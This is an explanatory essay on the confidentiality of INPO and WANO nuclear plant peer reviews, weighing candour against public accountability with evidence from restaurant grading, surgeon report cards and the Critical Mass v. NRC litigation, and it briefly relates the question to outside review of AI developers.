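# Confidential Industry Safety Reviews and Public Accountability: INPO, WANO and AI

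## What INPO and WANO reviews are and who may read them

Companies that run nuclear power plants inspect one another's safety practices and keep the results largely to themselves. American operators do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in Moscow in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, does the same job internationally. The operators were partly protecting themselves, because a bad accident anywhere hurts every company that owns a reactor. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima accident, which halted what many had expected to be a nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power.

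Neither INPO nor WANO is a government agency. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear safety for the government and checks plants against federal rules. INPO checks them against the industry's own standards, which often go further. INPO also wrote the third part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which came out in May 2026. That part dates from January 2025, when INPO had 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from their dues. The members included every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the country. Chief executives of the member companies fill most of INPO's board. Membership is voluntary, and Camacho reports that several reactor startups are hesitating to join.

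WANO's members have about 460 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. The association works through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a fifth is being prepared in Shanghai. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, so a WANO review of an American plant is also INPO's work.

### One review from start to finish

A peer review is an inspection of a company's safety practices by experts, mostly from other companies in the industry. WANO (2019) dates its first to 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Members must now host reviews, and since Fukushima WANO has moved towards a full review every four years with a follow-up after two, according to its *Peer Review*. In the United States, INPO makes its own visit at the two-year point, with a team whose size depends on the plant's performance.

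Preparation for a review starts long before the team arrives. Members send INPO operating data every month, and INPO staff who each follow about six stations search it for early signs of decline. The plant also prepares an information package for the review. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant who joined a review team in 2013, described one in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. It contained the plant layout, organisation charts, performance indicators, analyses of past events, and the plant's assessment of itself, and the team had it about six months ahead. For new reactors, WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) sets a minimum of one month and calls for a self-assessment that lists specific gaps and the remedy under way for each.

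A full team has roughly 18 to 25 people. The leader needs ten years in the industry and the rank of plant manager or similar, because the job involves telling plant managers what is wrong with their plant. The others need at least five years and experience as a supervisor or higher. Where possible, the team includes at least one person from each WANO region. The host plant also lends a senior employee to the team full-time. Under the WANO guideline for new reactors, this employee's duties include challenging the reviewers' facts and conclusions.

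The team then spends at least ten long working days on site. Reviewers tour the plant, watch people work, read documents, interview staff, and observe operating crews handling simulated emergencies. Each area under review has a "counterpart", a plant manager who answers questions and checks the reviewers' notes for mistakes, and the team pools its findings every day. Reviewers are supposed to behave as "partners, not inspectors", in the words of Nuclear Engineering International, though Kovynev concedes that nobody who likes their job enjoys the experience. INPO has put a good deal of effort into getting the facts agreed. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a pilot format at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota in which the team spent a week on site, returned to Atlanta for a week to start writing, and then sent a smaller group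 back to validate the findings.

The notes from these days are the most sensitive material in the process. They may refer to staff by level, but WANO wants individuals to stay anonymous and tells plants not to use the notes to justify action against anyone, partly because that would make people less open with the next team. It also asks plants to control who receives the notes, because readers who do not know the process could misinterpret them. These rules protect workers who talk to reviewers from their managers as well as from the press. A report could be made public without identifying any employee, so publication would not have to expose workers to their managers.

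The team uses its notes to write formal findings, in a standard form called an "area for improvement". Each one documents a gap between what the plant does and what excellent plants do, with the supporting observations, the actual or possible consequences, and the likely causes. Reviewers judge plants against a shared document of performance objectives and criteria covering 15 areas, from operations and maintenance to leadership. Kovynev likens it to a description of an ideal nuclear station. Because the standard is so high, a plant can obey every federal regulation and still receive areas for improvement, so outsiders would learn little about danger from a published list without details. Some findings are serious. For a new reactor, WANO marks a finding as "safety significant" if it would threaten nuclear safety unless the plant resolved it before loading fuel or starting the reactor for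 the first time. These findings typically concern crew performance, fire protection and control of the nuclear reaction.

INPO also gives the station an overall grade from 1 to 5 and short assessments of 13 areas, each with a forecast for the next six months. Between visits, INPO sorts stations into categories by how much attention they need. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, said that just under 70 percent of stations were in the category needing the least attention and that the target for 2030 is 90 percent. He did not name the stations in the other categories.

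Before leaving, the team goes through its conclusions with the station's managers to make sure they accept the factual basis. It then holds an exit meeting, where it presents the main areas for improvement directly to the company's chief executive. At the exit meetings of its halfway visits, INPO often adds comments, which it calls subjective and often intuitive, about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. INPO would probably leave most of these comments out of a public document.

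After the review, the company responds to each finding in writing, listing the causes, corrective actions, people responsible and due dates. WANO's regional centre offers help with difficult findings, and about two years later a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, checks whether the fixes worked. If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive talks to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the membership.

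### Who reads the results

INPO's basic rule is that members must not distribute its reports outside their own organisations. Members are also not to use the information for competitive advantage, and are to avoid bringing INPO documents into litigation. Even INPO's part of the NRC report, which anyone can download, is marked "Not for public distribution" on its cover page. INPO's board approved a policy on who receives copies of a plant's evaluation, but INPO's part of the report does not give the policy's terms.

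One outside reader, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), does get the reports. NEIL is a collective insurer whose members have instructed INPO to give it copies of their evaluations, and INPO's results affect what they pay. It underwrites essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to a rating agency's assessment in Captive International (2019). Members also have a stake in one another's grades, because NEIL has a contractual right to require each member to pay up to ten times its annual premium.

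The public gets the regulator's assessments instead, which are separate from INPO's grades. The NRC (2026) announced its annual letters on the nation's plants in March. It reported that every 2025 inspection finding and performance indicator for the Diablo Canyon plant in California was of very low safety significance.

The table gives the position in 2025–2026, as far as public sources establish it.

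| Reader | What reaches them, and in what form | What is firm and what is not |
|---|---|---|
| Plant managers | Daily briefings, draft observations to check, the final report; from INPO, a performance summary twice a quarter | Firm (NRC, WANO) |
| The company's chief executive | Exit meeting, formal report, INPO's 1–5 grade, the team's subjective comments | Firm (NRC) |
| The company's board | INPO briefing on the industry, the company's fleet and its stations, on invitation | Briefing firm (NRC); not established whether directors read the full report |
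| Other members | From INPO: event reports, trends and comparative performance data, without plant-specific evaluation details. From WANO: a members' website with peer review results | INPO's rule firm (NRC); not established how much detail WANO's website holds (WANO) |
| The insurer NEIL | Copies of INPO evaluation reports, plus other data | Firm (NRC) |
| The US regulator | Some operating data, selected generic documents, observation of some visits if the member agrees | Firm (NRC); the published summary of the agreement lists no reports on individual plants |
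| Regulators elsewhere | Whatever the host company chooses to share within WANO's rules | Firm for reviews of new reactors (WANO); not established for others |
| Investors | No INPO report or grade under INPO's rules | Not established whether lenders, shareholders or rating agencies learn grades informally |
| The public | No INPO report or grade; the regulator's own assessments | Firm (NRC, NRC) |

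The row for other members is the least certain. In 2014 Nuclear Engineering International reported that WANO's peer review reports went only to the host utility and the regional centres. By 2025 WANO was describing a members' website that "contains the results of operational Peer Reviews". The rule may have loosened, or the website may hold only summaries and lessons while the full reports remain restricted. It is also not established whether member chief executives currently see each other's INPO grades.

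Members learn about each other through plant visits as well as documents. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, many of them on visits to other companies' plants, and it counts what they learn there as one of the benefits. A maintenance manager who has spent two weeks inside a competitor's plant knows a lot about it without receiving the report.

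A poor INPO evaluation can raise a company's insurance costs, which its shareholders help to bear, but INPO's rules prevent those shareholders from seeing the evaluation.

### Candour, accountability and assurance

Candour here means willingness to reveal safety problems. Reviews need it from plant staff when they talk to reviewers, and from reviewers when they write down what they think. INPO claims that secrecy protects both, because misuse of its reports by outsiders would make it harder to get information from members and to identify weaknesses candidly. The candour argument is the general claim that people reveal more safety problems when they know the findings will not be published. Nuclear Engineering International gives WANO's version, in which publicity would leave reviewers with less and worse information.

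Accountability means that outsiders can learn how a company performs and impose consequences. INPO lists accountability among its core characteristics, but it means pressure from fellow members and higher insurance rates. That pressure may well be effective, perhaps more so than anything the public could apply, but people in a town next to a reactor still cannot find out how the plant did.

Assurance gives outsiders grounds to accept a safety claim, and it is verifiable when they can check those grounds themselves. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, offered unverifiable assurance when he told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A Californian living near Diablo Canyon may reasonably take comfort from this, but cannot look up what INPO found there. Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending plans to cut the NRC's own inspections.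 If those cuts go ahead, oversight will depend more on reviews that the public cannot read.

Partial disclosure means releasing only some findings, or releasing them only to some readers. INPO already does this, since its insurer reads the reports and its regulator gets some of the data. Nuclear power and the developers of advanced artificial intelligence both face the question of whether they could disclose more without reducing the information reviewers receive, because outside reviewers of AI also need to see things that a company will not publish. In AI, the people asking for assurance include the public, governments and rival states, and it is unclear whether findings can stay secret enough to be frank and still give outsiders grounds for trust.

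## Does secrecy make operators more candid?

The argument that secrecy makes operators more candid is plausible, and American courts have accepted it. But safety also depends on companies fixing the problems their staff admit to.

### Why a worker might stay quiet

Suppose a maintenance supervisor knows that a crew sometimes signs off checks on a backup pump without doing them. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The paperwork looks fine, so a visiting team with two weeks on site could easily miss the problem. Whether the review catches it depends mostly on whether the supervisor brings it up.

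There are good reasons to do so. The visitors have probably met the same shortcut at another plant and know how managers there stopped it. A formal finding may also persuade the company to hire another technician, and the pump gets attention before anyone needs it in an emergency. Call the value of all this G. The risk is that the finding gets out. The regulator might then impose a penalty, lawyers might use the report in a suit, newspapers might pick it up, and the supervisor might be looking for a new job. Call that loss L, and call the chance that the finding becomes public q. The supervisor does better by disclosing the problem if

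G > qL

Secrecy lowers q, the chance of publication, without changing G or L. If G is 10 and L is 200, the supervisor speaks up only when q is below 5 percent. If INPO published every report, q would be close to 1 and the supervisor would say nothing.

Secrecy makes no difference for some problems. Suppose q is 2 percent under secrecy, because documents sometimes leak, and 100 percent under publication. Staff will mention a problem under either rule if G is greater than L. They will hide it under either rule if L is more than 50 times G, which is probably the case for problems that could lead to criminal charges, such as falsified safety records. Secrecy changes the decision only when L is between G and 50 times G, as with problems that are embarrassing but survivable.

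Some of the loss does not depend on publicity. The supervisor's boss may be angry whether or not a newspaper hears about the pump, and a poor INPO grade can still raise the company's insurance costs. If P is these private losses, the condition becomes G > P + qL, and keeping reports from the public does not reduce P. WANO's rule that plants should not use reviewers' notes against individuals reduces P for ordinary workers, but the insurance link increases it for the executives who influence how open the plant will be.

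Staying quiet is risky too, because the reviewers may find the shortcut anyway or the pump may fail. A supervisor who takes that possibility seriously has a larger G. So secrecy should matter least for problems that staff find frightening and most for those they consider a remote danger, though they will sometimes misjudge the danger.

Reviewers face a similar choice about how blunt to be. A manager who writes a harsh report on another company's plant can expect an outside team to review their own within a few years, and publishing the reports would make criticism more damaging to both plants.

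### Problems found and problems fixed

Publication should also have an opposing effect, because a company has more reason to spend money on a problem once customers, regulators and neighbours know about it. Safety depends on the share of all problems that the company repairs, which is the share that staff reveal multiplied by the share of those that the company repairs. The table uses invented figures to show how the two effects trade off.

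| Invented case | Share revealed | Share of those repaired | Share of all problems repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Publicity | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Secrecy with weak follow-up | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Publicity with less fearful staff | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |

Secrecy leads to more repairs in the first two rows, but modest changes to the figures would reverse the order. Secrecy does worse than publicity if its repair rate falls below about 53 percent (47.5 divided by 90). The two also become equal if staff reveal about 66 percent of problems under publicity instead of 50.

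More generally, secrecy leads to more repairs when it raises disclosure by a larger factor than publicity raises the repair rate. In the first two rows those factors are 1.8 and about 1.36. If companies already repair 70 percent of secret findings, publicity can raise that rate by a factor of 1.43 at most, because they cannot repair more than 100 percent. On this measure, the more reliably an industry fixes its secret findings, the less it has to gain from publication. This makes the follow-up visits at least as important to the case for secrecy as the confidentiality rule.

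The calculation counts all problems equally, so its totals mean little if the 10 percent that staff hide under secrecy include one that would melt the reactor core. It also gives no weight to the public's interest in knowing how a plant is doing, apart from any effect on repairs.

Nobody appears to have published any of these percentages for nuclear plants, or an estimate of G, L or q. The share revealed is hard to measure even in principle, because nobody can count the problems that staff kept to themselves. Investigators could estimate it roughly by checking whether staff had known the causes of later equipment failures and not told the reviewers. The repair rate under secrecy would be much easier to measure, because follow-up visits already produce the raw figures. INPO and WANO could release an industry-wide percentage without naming anyone.

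Researchers have measured parts of the sum in other industries, mostly on the repair side.

### What publication did to restaurants and surgeons

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade on a card in the window. An A meant at least 90 out of 100, a B 80 to 89, and a C 70 to 79. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the county's inspections from 1996 to 1998 along with tax records of what 13,544 restaurants earned. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times and inspectors arrived on random dates, which helped separate the effect of the cards from other changes.

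Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, where restaurants had to display grade cards, and by 3.25 points where display was voluntary. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants, which is nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7 percent at B-grade restaurants and fell by about 1 percent at C-grade restaurants. This is good evidence that firms clean up when customers can see the grade, but almost no evidence about candour, because a health inspector can check food temperatures and look for cockroaches without relying on staff to disclose problems.

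Jin and Leslie also reported a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. This became the study's most famous result, but it has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* because, while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they had found that hospital admissions were too noisy to show even an effect of that size reliably. They extended the Los Angeles data from five years to 26. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards came in, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found the same apparent effect.

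In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. The title of Handan-Nader and Ho's (2019) response asks whether grading in Los Angeles immediately cut illness by 20 percent across all of Southern California. Such a large effect seems unlikely from window cards in one county. By then, though, the illness figure had come up in 61 percent of the debates about adopting restaurant grades that Ho and colleagues identified. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand.

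The result from New York City is more encouraging. Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg compared 2011–2015 with 2006–2010 and found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state after letter grades began, as reported in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This is also a before-and-after comparison of one place with its neighbours, so a local outbreak or trend could distort the result in the same way.

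Publication may also change what inspectors write down. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho's research found that restaurant hygiene grading led to grade inflation in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. An inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may be tempted to round up. If this happened in published nuclear reviews, reviewers would be less candid, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the rising grades would look like improvement.

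Heart surgery is the clearest case of publication doing harm, at least for a while. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania started doing both. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but surgeons can see things about a patient that are not in any database. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It followed everyone hospitalized with a heart attack as well as everyone who had a bypass, because hospitals can decline to operate on a risky patient but can hardly turn away someone having a heart attack.

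Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states, by 2.4 to 5.3 percent on measures of how much hospital care they had needed the year before, but heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of getting a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent, and the whole increase came from healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from a base of 5.5 percent.

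Researchers had earlier studied only people who had the operation and concluded that the report cards were a great success. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result, finding that deaths among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point. So the published figure improved while heart attack patients, especially the sickest, got worse care. Surgeons were fairly open about the reason. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

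They did not conclude that report cards are always a bad idea. Their data covered at most the first four years, and they thought the long-run benefits might be large. They also found that more of the sickest patients were going to teaching hospitals, which was probably good for those patients. They suggested reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation, because a hospital would then gain less from picking its patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) draws on this work and a later study by Chen and Meinecke, and concludes that report cards improve quality and distort the choice of patients only when the public can see them.

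A nuclear plant may have some say in what reviewers see, such as which crew goes into the simulator or which jobs are under way that week, and reviewers have to trust it not to abuse this. Publishing the grades would give plant managers more reason to arrange the visit to make the plant look good. The results would then look better but be less useful to everyone, including the insurer.

### What protection did for doctors

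Evidence on whether people say more when the law protects them comes mainly from American hospitals, where doctors review each other's competence. Benson, Benson and Stein (2016), in *Hospital Quality Improvement*, describe how these reviews gained their legal protection. In the 1980s hospitals were reluctant to accuse doctors who might sue them, and often let a bad doctor resign quietly and work elsewhere. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that shields reviewers from most claims for damages. The states went further. All except New Jersey keep at least some peer review evidence out of court, and all but ten protect its confidentiality.

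The 1986 law also requires hospitals to report serious actions against doctors, such as restricting their right to practise there for more than 30 days. The reports go to a national data bank that hospitals must check before taking on a doctor. *State Medical Peer Review: High Cost But No Benefit* (Scheutzow, 1999) used these reports to test whether legal protection for peer review works. It sorted the states by how strong their protection was and compared how many actions their hospitals reported. As Benson and colleagues summarise it, the only measure that affected reporting was a strong penalty for failing to report. In terms of the model, raising the penalty for silence worked and lowering q did not.

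This is weaker evidence against secrecy than it sounds, because the data bank counts punishments. Scheutzow concedes in a footnote that the best peer review might catch a doctor's problems early enough that nobody needs to take action. The study assumes otherwise because hospitals were reporting very few actions compared with other signs of incompetence. That may be reasonable for hospitals, but INPO is trying to encourage early admissions that would never show up in such a count. A penalty for not reporting might also have led hospitals to file paperwork on cases they were already dealing with, without making anyone more open in the review itself. And since nearly every state had some protection, the study mostly compares strong protection with weak protection and cannot show what would happen with none.

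Benson and colleagues want to abolish the protections. They argue that when insiders judge insiders in secret, some doctors are punished unfairly with no outside check, while others get off too lightly. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has criticised hospitals for failing to detect problems and for widespread under-reporting, and has counted hospitals that had never filed a report. The government can take away the immunity of a hospital that persistently fails to report, but according to Benson and colleagues it had never done so.

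Hospital reviewers usually work alongside the person they are judging. In a survey that Benson and colleagues cite, outside reviews made up less than 1 percent of all reviews at 87 percent of hospitals. INPO's teams come mostly from outside the company and do not decide whether an individual keeps a job, so grudges and favours should have less influence. The lesson about penalties probably does carry over, since a reviewer's promise of confidentiality gives a plant no reason to report something it would rather not disclose.

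INPO's work is more like confidential reporting of mistakes than disciplinary review. The Federal Lawyer (2013) describes a 2005 law, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, that lets American healthcare providers voluntarily share data on adverse events. NASA's aviation reporting system also collects accounts of things that went wrong. It is difficult to learn from such schemes how much the protection matters. Even when people file many reports, nobody knows how many mistakes went unreported, or how many people would have reported without the protection. And because the 2005 law is federal, researchers can't compare states with and without it.

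### Candour inside INPO

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the fullest account of how INPO influences its members. It draws on well over a hundred interviews and on INPO documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility subject to freedom-of-information law. Rees describes poor safety practices across the industry before Three Mile Island, when managers tended to run reactors much as they had run coal plants, with little appreciation of the extra danger. Rees gives INPO a large share of the credit for the later improvement.

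Most of that credit is for the pressure INPO applied. When Rees was writing, INPO announced at an annual meeting of chief executives which plants had done well and which had done badly. If a plant's managers would not act on a finding, INPO went to their superiors, and Rees describes in detail how it got the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to replace its managers. Here q is low and P is high, so managers have much more to fear from one another than from the newspapers.

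This history is better evidence that INPO gets equipment repaired than that it makes operators candid. A chief executive who expects to stand up in front of competitors next year will probably get a faulty pump fixed. But a plant manager who could lose the job over a bad evaluation has a reason to hide things from INPO, whether or not the public ever reads the report. The history also covers only one industry, with nothing to compare it to. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and companies gained experience over the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, let alone how much its secrecy did.

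One comparison comes close to testing candour directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported on an anti-nuclear project at Public Citizen that had obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993. The project would not say how it got them, and the newspaper could not confirm that they were genuine. The project compared them with the NRC's public reports for the same years, which mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings in the INPO reports. The INPO reports listed 35 problems with operator training and qualification nationwide, compared with 13 in the NRC's. They also described rusted components and unrealistic emergency exercises.

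Public Citizen took this as a sign of weak regulation. A defender of secrecy could use the same numbers, because reviewers who promised confidentiality recorded more than twice as many training problems as inspectors who publish their findings. Neither reading is very secure. An NRC spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that INPO looks at matters beyond those the agency regulates, so its lists ought to be longer. NRC inspectors also had access to INPO's findings, so the NRC may have known about problems it left out of its public reports. The episode does at least suggest that q was above zero even under INPO's rules.

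The chemical industry's experience suggests that pressure from fellow companies does not always get things fixed. Chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research by Andrew King, which found that the programme did not make its members improve. It did reassure investors, since an accident at one company now did much less damage to other companies' share prices. The parallel with nuclear power is loose, because nuclear operators face inspections and higher insurance premiums for poor results. Still, outsiders who cannot read the findings would have trouble telling whether an industry has become safer or just better at reassuring people.

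Some people close to the nuclear reviews thought they could still work with some publicity. The Sillin report, a 1985 study for the utilities by a group of industry leaders, recommended that INPO publicly name the plants with excellent performance and those in need of special attention. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, made a similar proposal for chronic poor performers. Under either proposal, INPO could have kept its detailed findings and most of what staff told reviewers private, while publicity gave the weakest plants a reason to improve. The industry accepted everything in the Sillin report except the recommendation to name plants, so nobody found out whether staff at those plants would have stopped talking to reviewers.

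## The lawsuit over access to INPO reports

Public Citizen spent years trying to obtain confidential INPO reports through the courts before it got hold of others from 1992 and 1993. Its anti-nuclear branch, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for copies in 1984 and was still litigating in early 1993, but it lost the case. Until 2019, the rule the judges set helped determine which business information the federal government could keep secret.

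### What Critical Mass wanted to read

The documents were INPO reports on equipment failures and mistakes at nuclear plants. INPO collects and analyses information about these events and circulates the results to the industry. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), INPO's analysts depend on candid comments from plant employees. INPO also sent the reports to the NRC, which had agreed not to pass them on without INPO's consent.

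In June 1982, two years before the lawsuit, Critical Mass asked for 19 categories of documents for its annual study of reactor mishaps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) withheld the INPO reports it found but attached a list of their titles, including about 100 event reports from 1981 alone. The titles give a good idea of what such reports cover, from "Missing Hinge Pin" to "Dropped Fuel Assembly" and "Radiation Overexposure of Maintenance Personnel". A reader of the list could learn that workers had received too much radiation, but not at which plant or why.

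Each of these reports explains one failure, or one type of failure, so that other plants can avoid it. INPO also writes graded evaluations of whole stations, but Critical Mass did not sue for those and the judges did not rule on them. The Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law behind the request, covers only records that federal agencies hold, so it does not cover an evaluation that stays with INPO, the plant's owner and the insurer, whatever judges think about candour. The main exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a plant owner that is itself federally owned.

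### Exemption 4 and the National Parks test

The Act lets anyone request an agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". A "person" can be a company or an association, which left the NRC to show that INPO's reports were both commercial and confidential.

According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the appeals judges who first heard the case considered the non-profit INPO's safety reports commercial because its members sold electricity for profit and releasing the reports could materially affect their fortunes. The second reason is weaker now because in 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the commercial consequences of disclosure do not by themselves make information commercial.

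An account of how a pump failed at a working power station would probably still qualify as commercial information, but a report on how well managers handle safety might be harder to protect. In 2021 a New York judge declined to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that it was closely connected to matters like sales or profits. The same year, however, a Washington judge accepted that reports on a bank's controls against money laundering were commercial.

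The dispute was mostly over the meaning of "confidential", which the Act does not define. The leading case was *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), about audits and other financial records that companies running concessions in national parks had to give the government. The D.C. Circuit held that such records were confidential only if their release was likely either to impair the government's ability to get necessary information in future or to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. It was not enough that the company usually kept them private. The government could not rely on the first ground in that case, because the companies were required to hand over their records.

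The first ground resembles the candour argument, applied to what INPO tells the government. If the NRC published INPO's reports, INPO might stop sending them. But the NRC regulates INPO's members and could order them to produce the reports.

### The evidence that the judges asked for

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Reg. Com'n* in September 1986. He accepted that the agency could compel the reports but thought it better to get them voluntarily than to have them "delivered up under compulsion in circumstances less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness".

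In 1987 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling. It reasoned that the NRC would not lose the information if INPO stopped cooperating, because the agency could order operators to hand over the reports. The panel required the NRC to show that getting the reports another way created a significant risk of making them less valuable. It sent the case back to Jackson for evidence on this point and told him to also consider the effect of disclosure on the NRC's efficiency. INPO then joined the lawsuit. In the district court's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), Jackson ruled for the agency again, this time because disclosure would harm its efficiency and its cooperation with INPO.

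A second appeals panel rejected that reasoning in April 1991 and asked for more evidence about the quality of the reports, particularly testimony from working-level employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts. Such testimony is the evidence most needed in the debate over secrecy. It would have been imperfect, because the witnesses would have been predicting their own behaviour and many would have worked for companies that wanted secrecy. But Critical Mass's lawyers could have asked them whether they feared press coverage or their own managers.

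That hearing never took place. Two of the three panel judges had written separately to criticise the *National Parks* test itself, and the NRC and INPO asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The D.C. Circuit granted the request and cancelled the panel's judgment in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991).

### A new rule for volunteered information

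On 21 August 1992 the full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Judge Buckley, who had partly dissented in 1987, wrote the majority opinion. The NRC and INPO had wanted the court to abandon the *National Parks* test, but Buckley respected precedent and kept it. Seven other appeals courts had adopted the test and none had rejected it. He did limit it to information that people must give the government. Commercial information that someone provides voluntarily would count as confidential if it was of a kind that the provider "would not customarily release to the public".

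Buckley's main reason was that the government faces a different risk in each case. Information it compels will keep coming but may become less reliable, while people who volunteer information may stop providing it. Someone who must hand over records has to show significant commercial harm to keep them from the public, but the majority thought that volunteers were entitled to privacy whatever their reason for wanting it. After eight years of litigation over one set of reports, the majority understandably also wanted a rule that agencies could apply without a trial each time.

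The majority did not need the employees' testimony, because Buckley considered it "a matter of common sense" that publishing volunteered information would jeopardise its supply. That is probably right about INPO, which had made confidentiality a condition of sharing. But his reasoning concerns what INPO tells the NRC, and the candour argument is about what plant staff tell INPO. If INPO had stopped sending reports to the government but kept circulating them among its members, staff would have had no new reason to keep quiet. The decision is therefore good authority for the claim that a regulator must keep its promises to get voluntary reports, but weak authority for the claim that workers need secrecy to speak openly.

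### The objection about compulsion

Critical Mass warned that agencies and industries could work together to abuse the new rule. An agency with the power to demand a report could agree to take it "voluntarily", and the public would lose the right to see it. Critical Mass alleged that something like this had already happened. It said the NRC had planned to greatly expand compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and give the agency access to the results.

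The majority did not decide whether this was true. Buckley replied that nothing in the Act obliges agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public, and that the NRC could judge for itself how best to get what it needed. This is a fair reading of the Act, which covers access to records and does not tell agencies what records to collect. But it does little to reduce an agency's incentive to rely on voluntary reports, which save it the trouble of writing and enforcing a rule. Keeping the reports confidential also spares the agency embarrassment, because they may show that it was slow to act on known hazards.

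Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote the dissent. She pointed out that the NRC had conceded it could compel these reports, and thought that seeing them, along with the agency's response, would show the public how well the NRC was doing its job, which was the purpose of the Act. Under the majority's test, she argued, a company could make a type of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable or whether publication would hurt anyone. She quoted an earlier dissent by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge in Boston, on the temptation for officials to "follow the path of least resistance and say 'confidential'".

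The dissent also accused the majority of narrowing *National Parks* while claiming to follow it, since courts had applied that precedent to volunteered information for years. One of Ginsburg's examples was a 1990 case about silicone breast implants, in which the Food and Drug Administration had refused to release animal test results and surveys of consumer complaints that had been submitted voluntarily. The trial judge rejected the agency's position, partly because it could have compelled submission of the same material. Under the majority's rule, the outcome could easily have been different, because few companies customarily publish evidence that reflects badly on their products.

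The implant case is a better argument against the majority's rule than INPO's reports. A company that has tested its product on animals has the results whether or not the public will see them, while an INPO report may depend on a technician being willing to explain a mistake. *National Parks* allowed judges to treat the two cases differently, although they had spent years trying to apply it to INPO's reports. The majority's rule was much quicker to apply, but it gave both kinds of document the same protection.

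Critical Mass appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case on 22 March 1993. The Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993) explained that the appeals court's ruling mattered so much because anyone suing under the Act can choose to file in Washington. Companies can generally do the same when they sue to stop an agency from releasing their information.

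The department also told agencies to treat a submission as required only if they had actually used their authority to require it. A report was therefore voluntary if the agency could have demanded it but had not, which confirmed that the route Critical Mass had complained of was open. But information that bidders for government contracts must include still counted as required, even though nobody has to bid, and the department expected most business information to remain under the stricter test.

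### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

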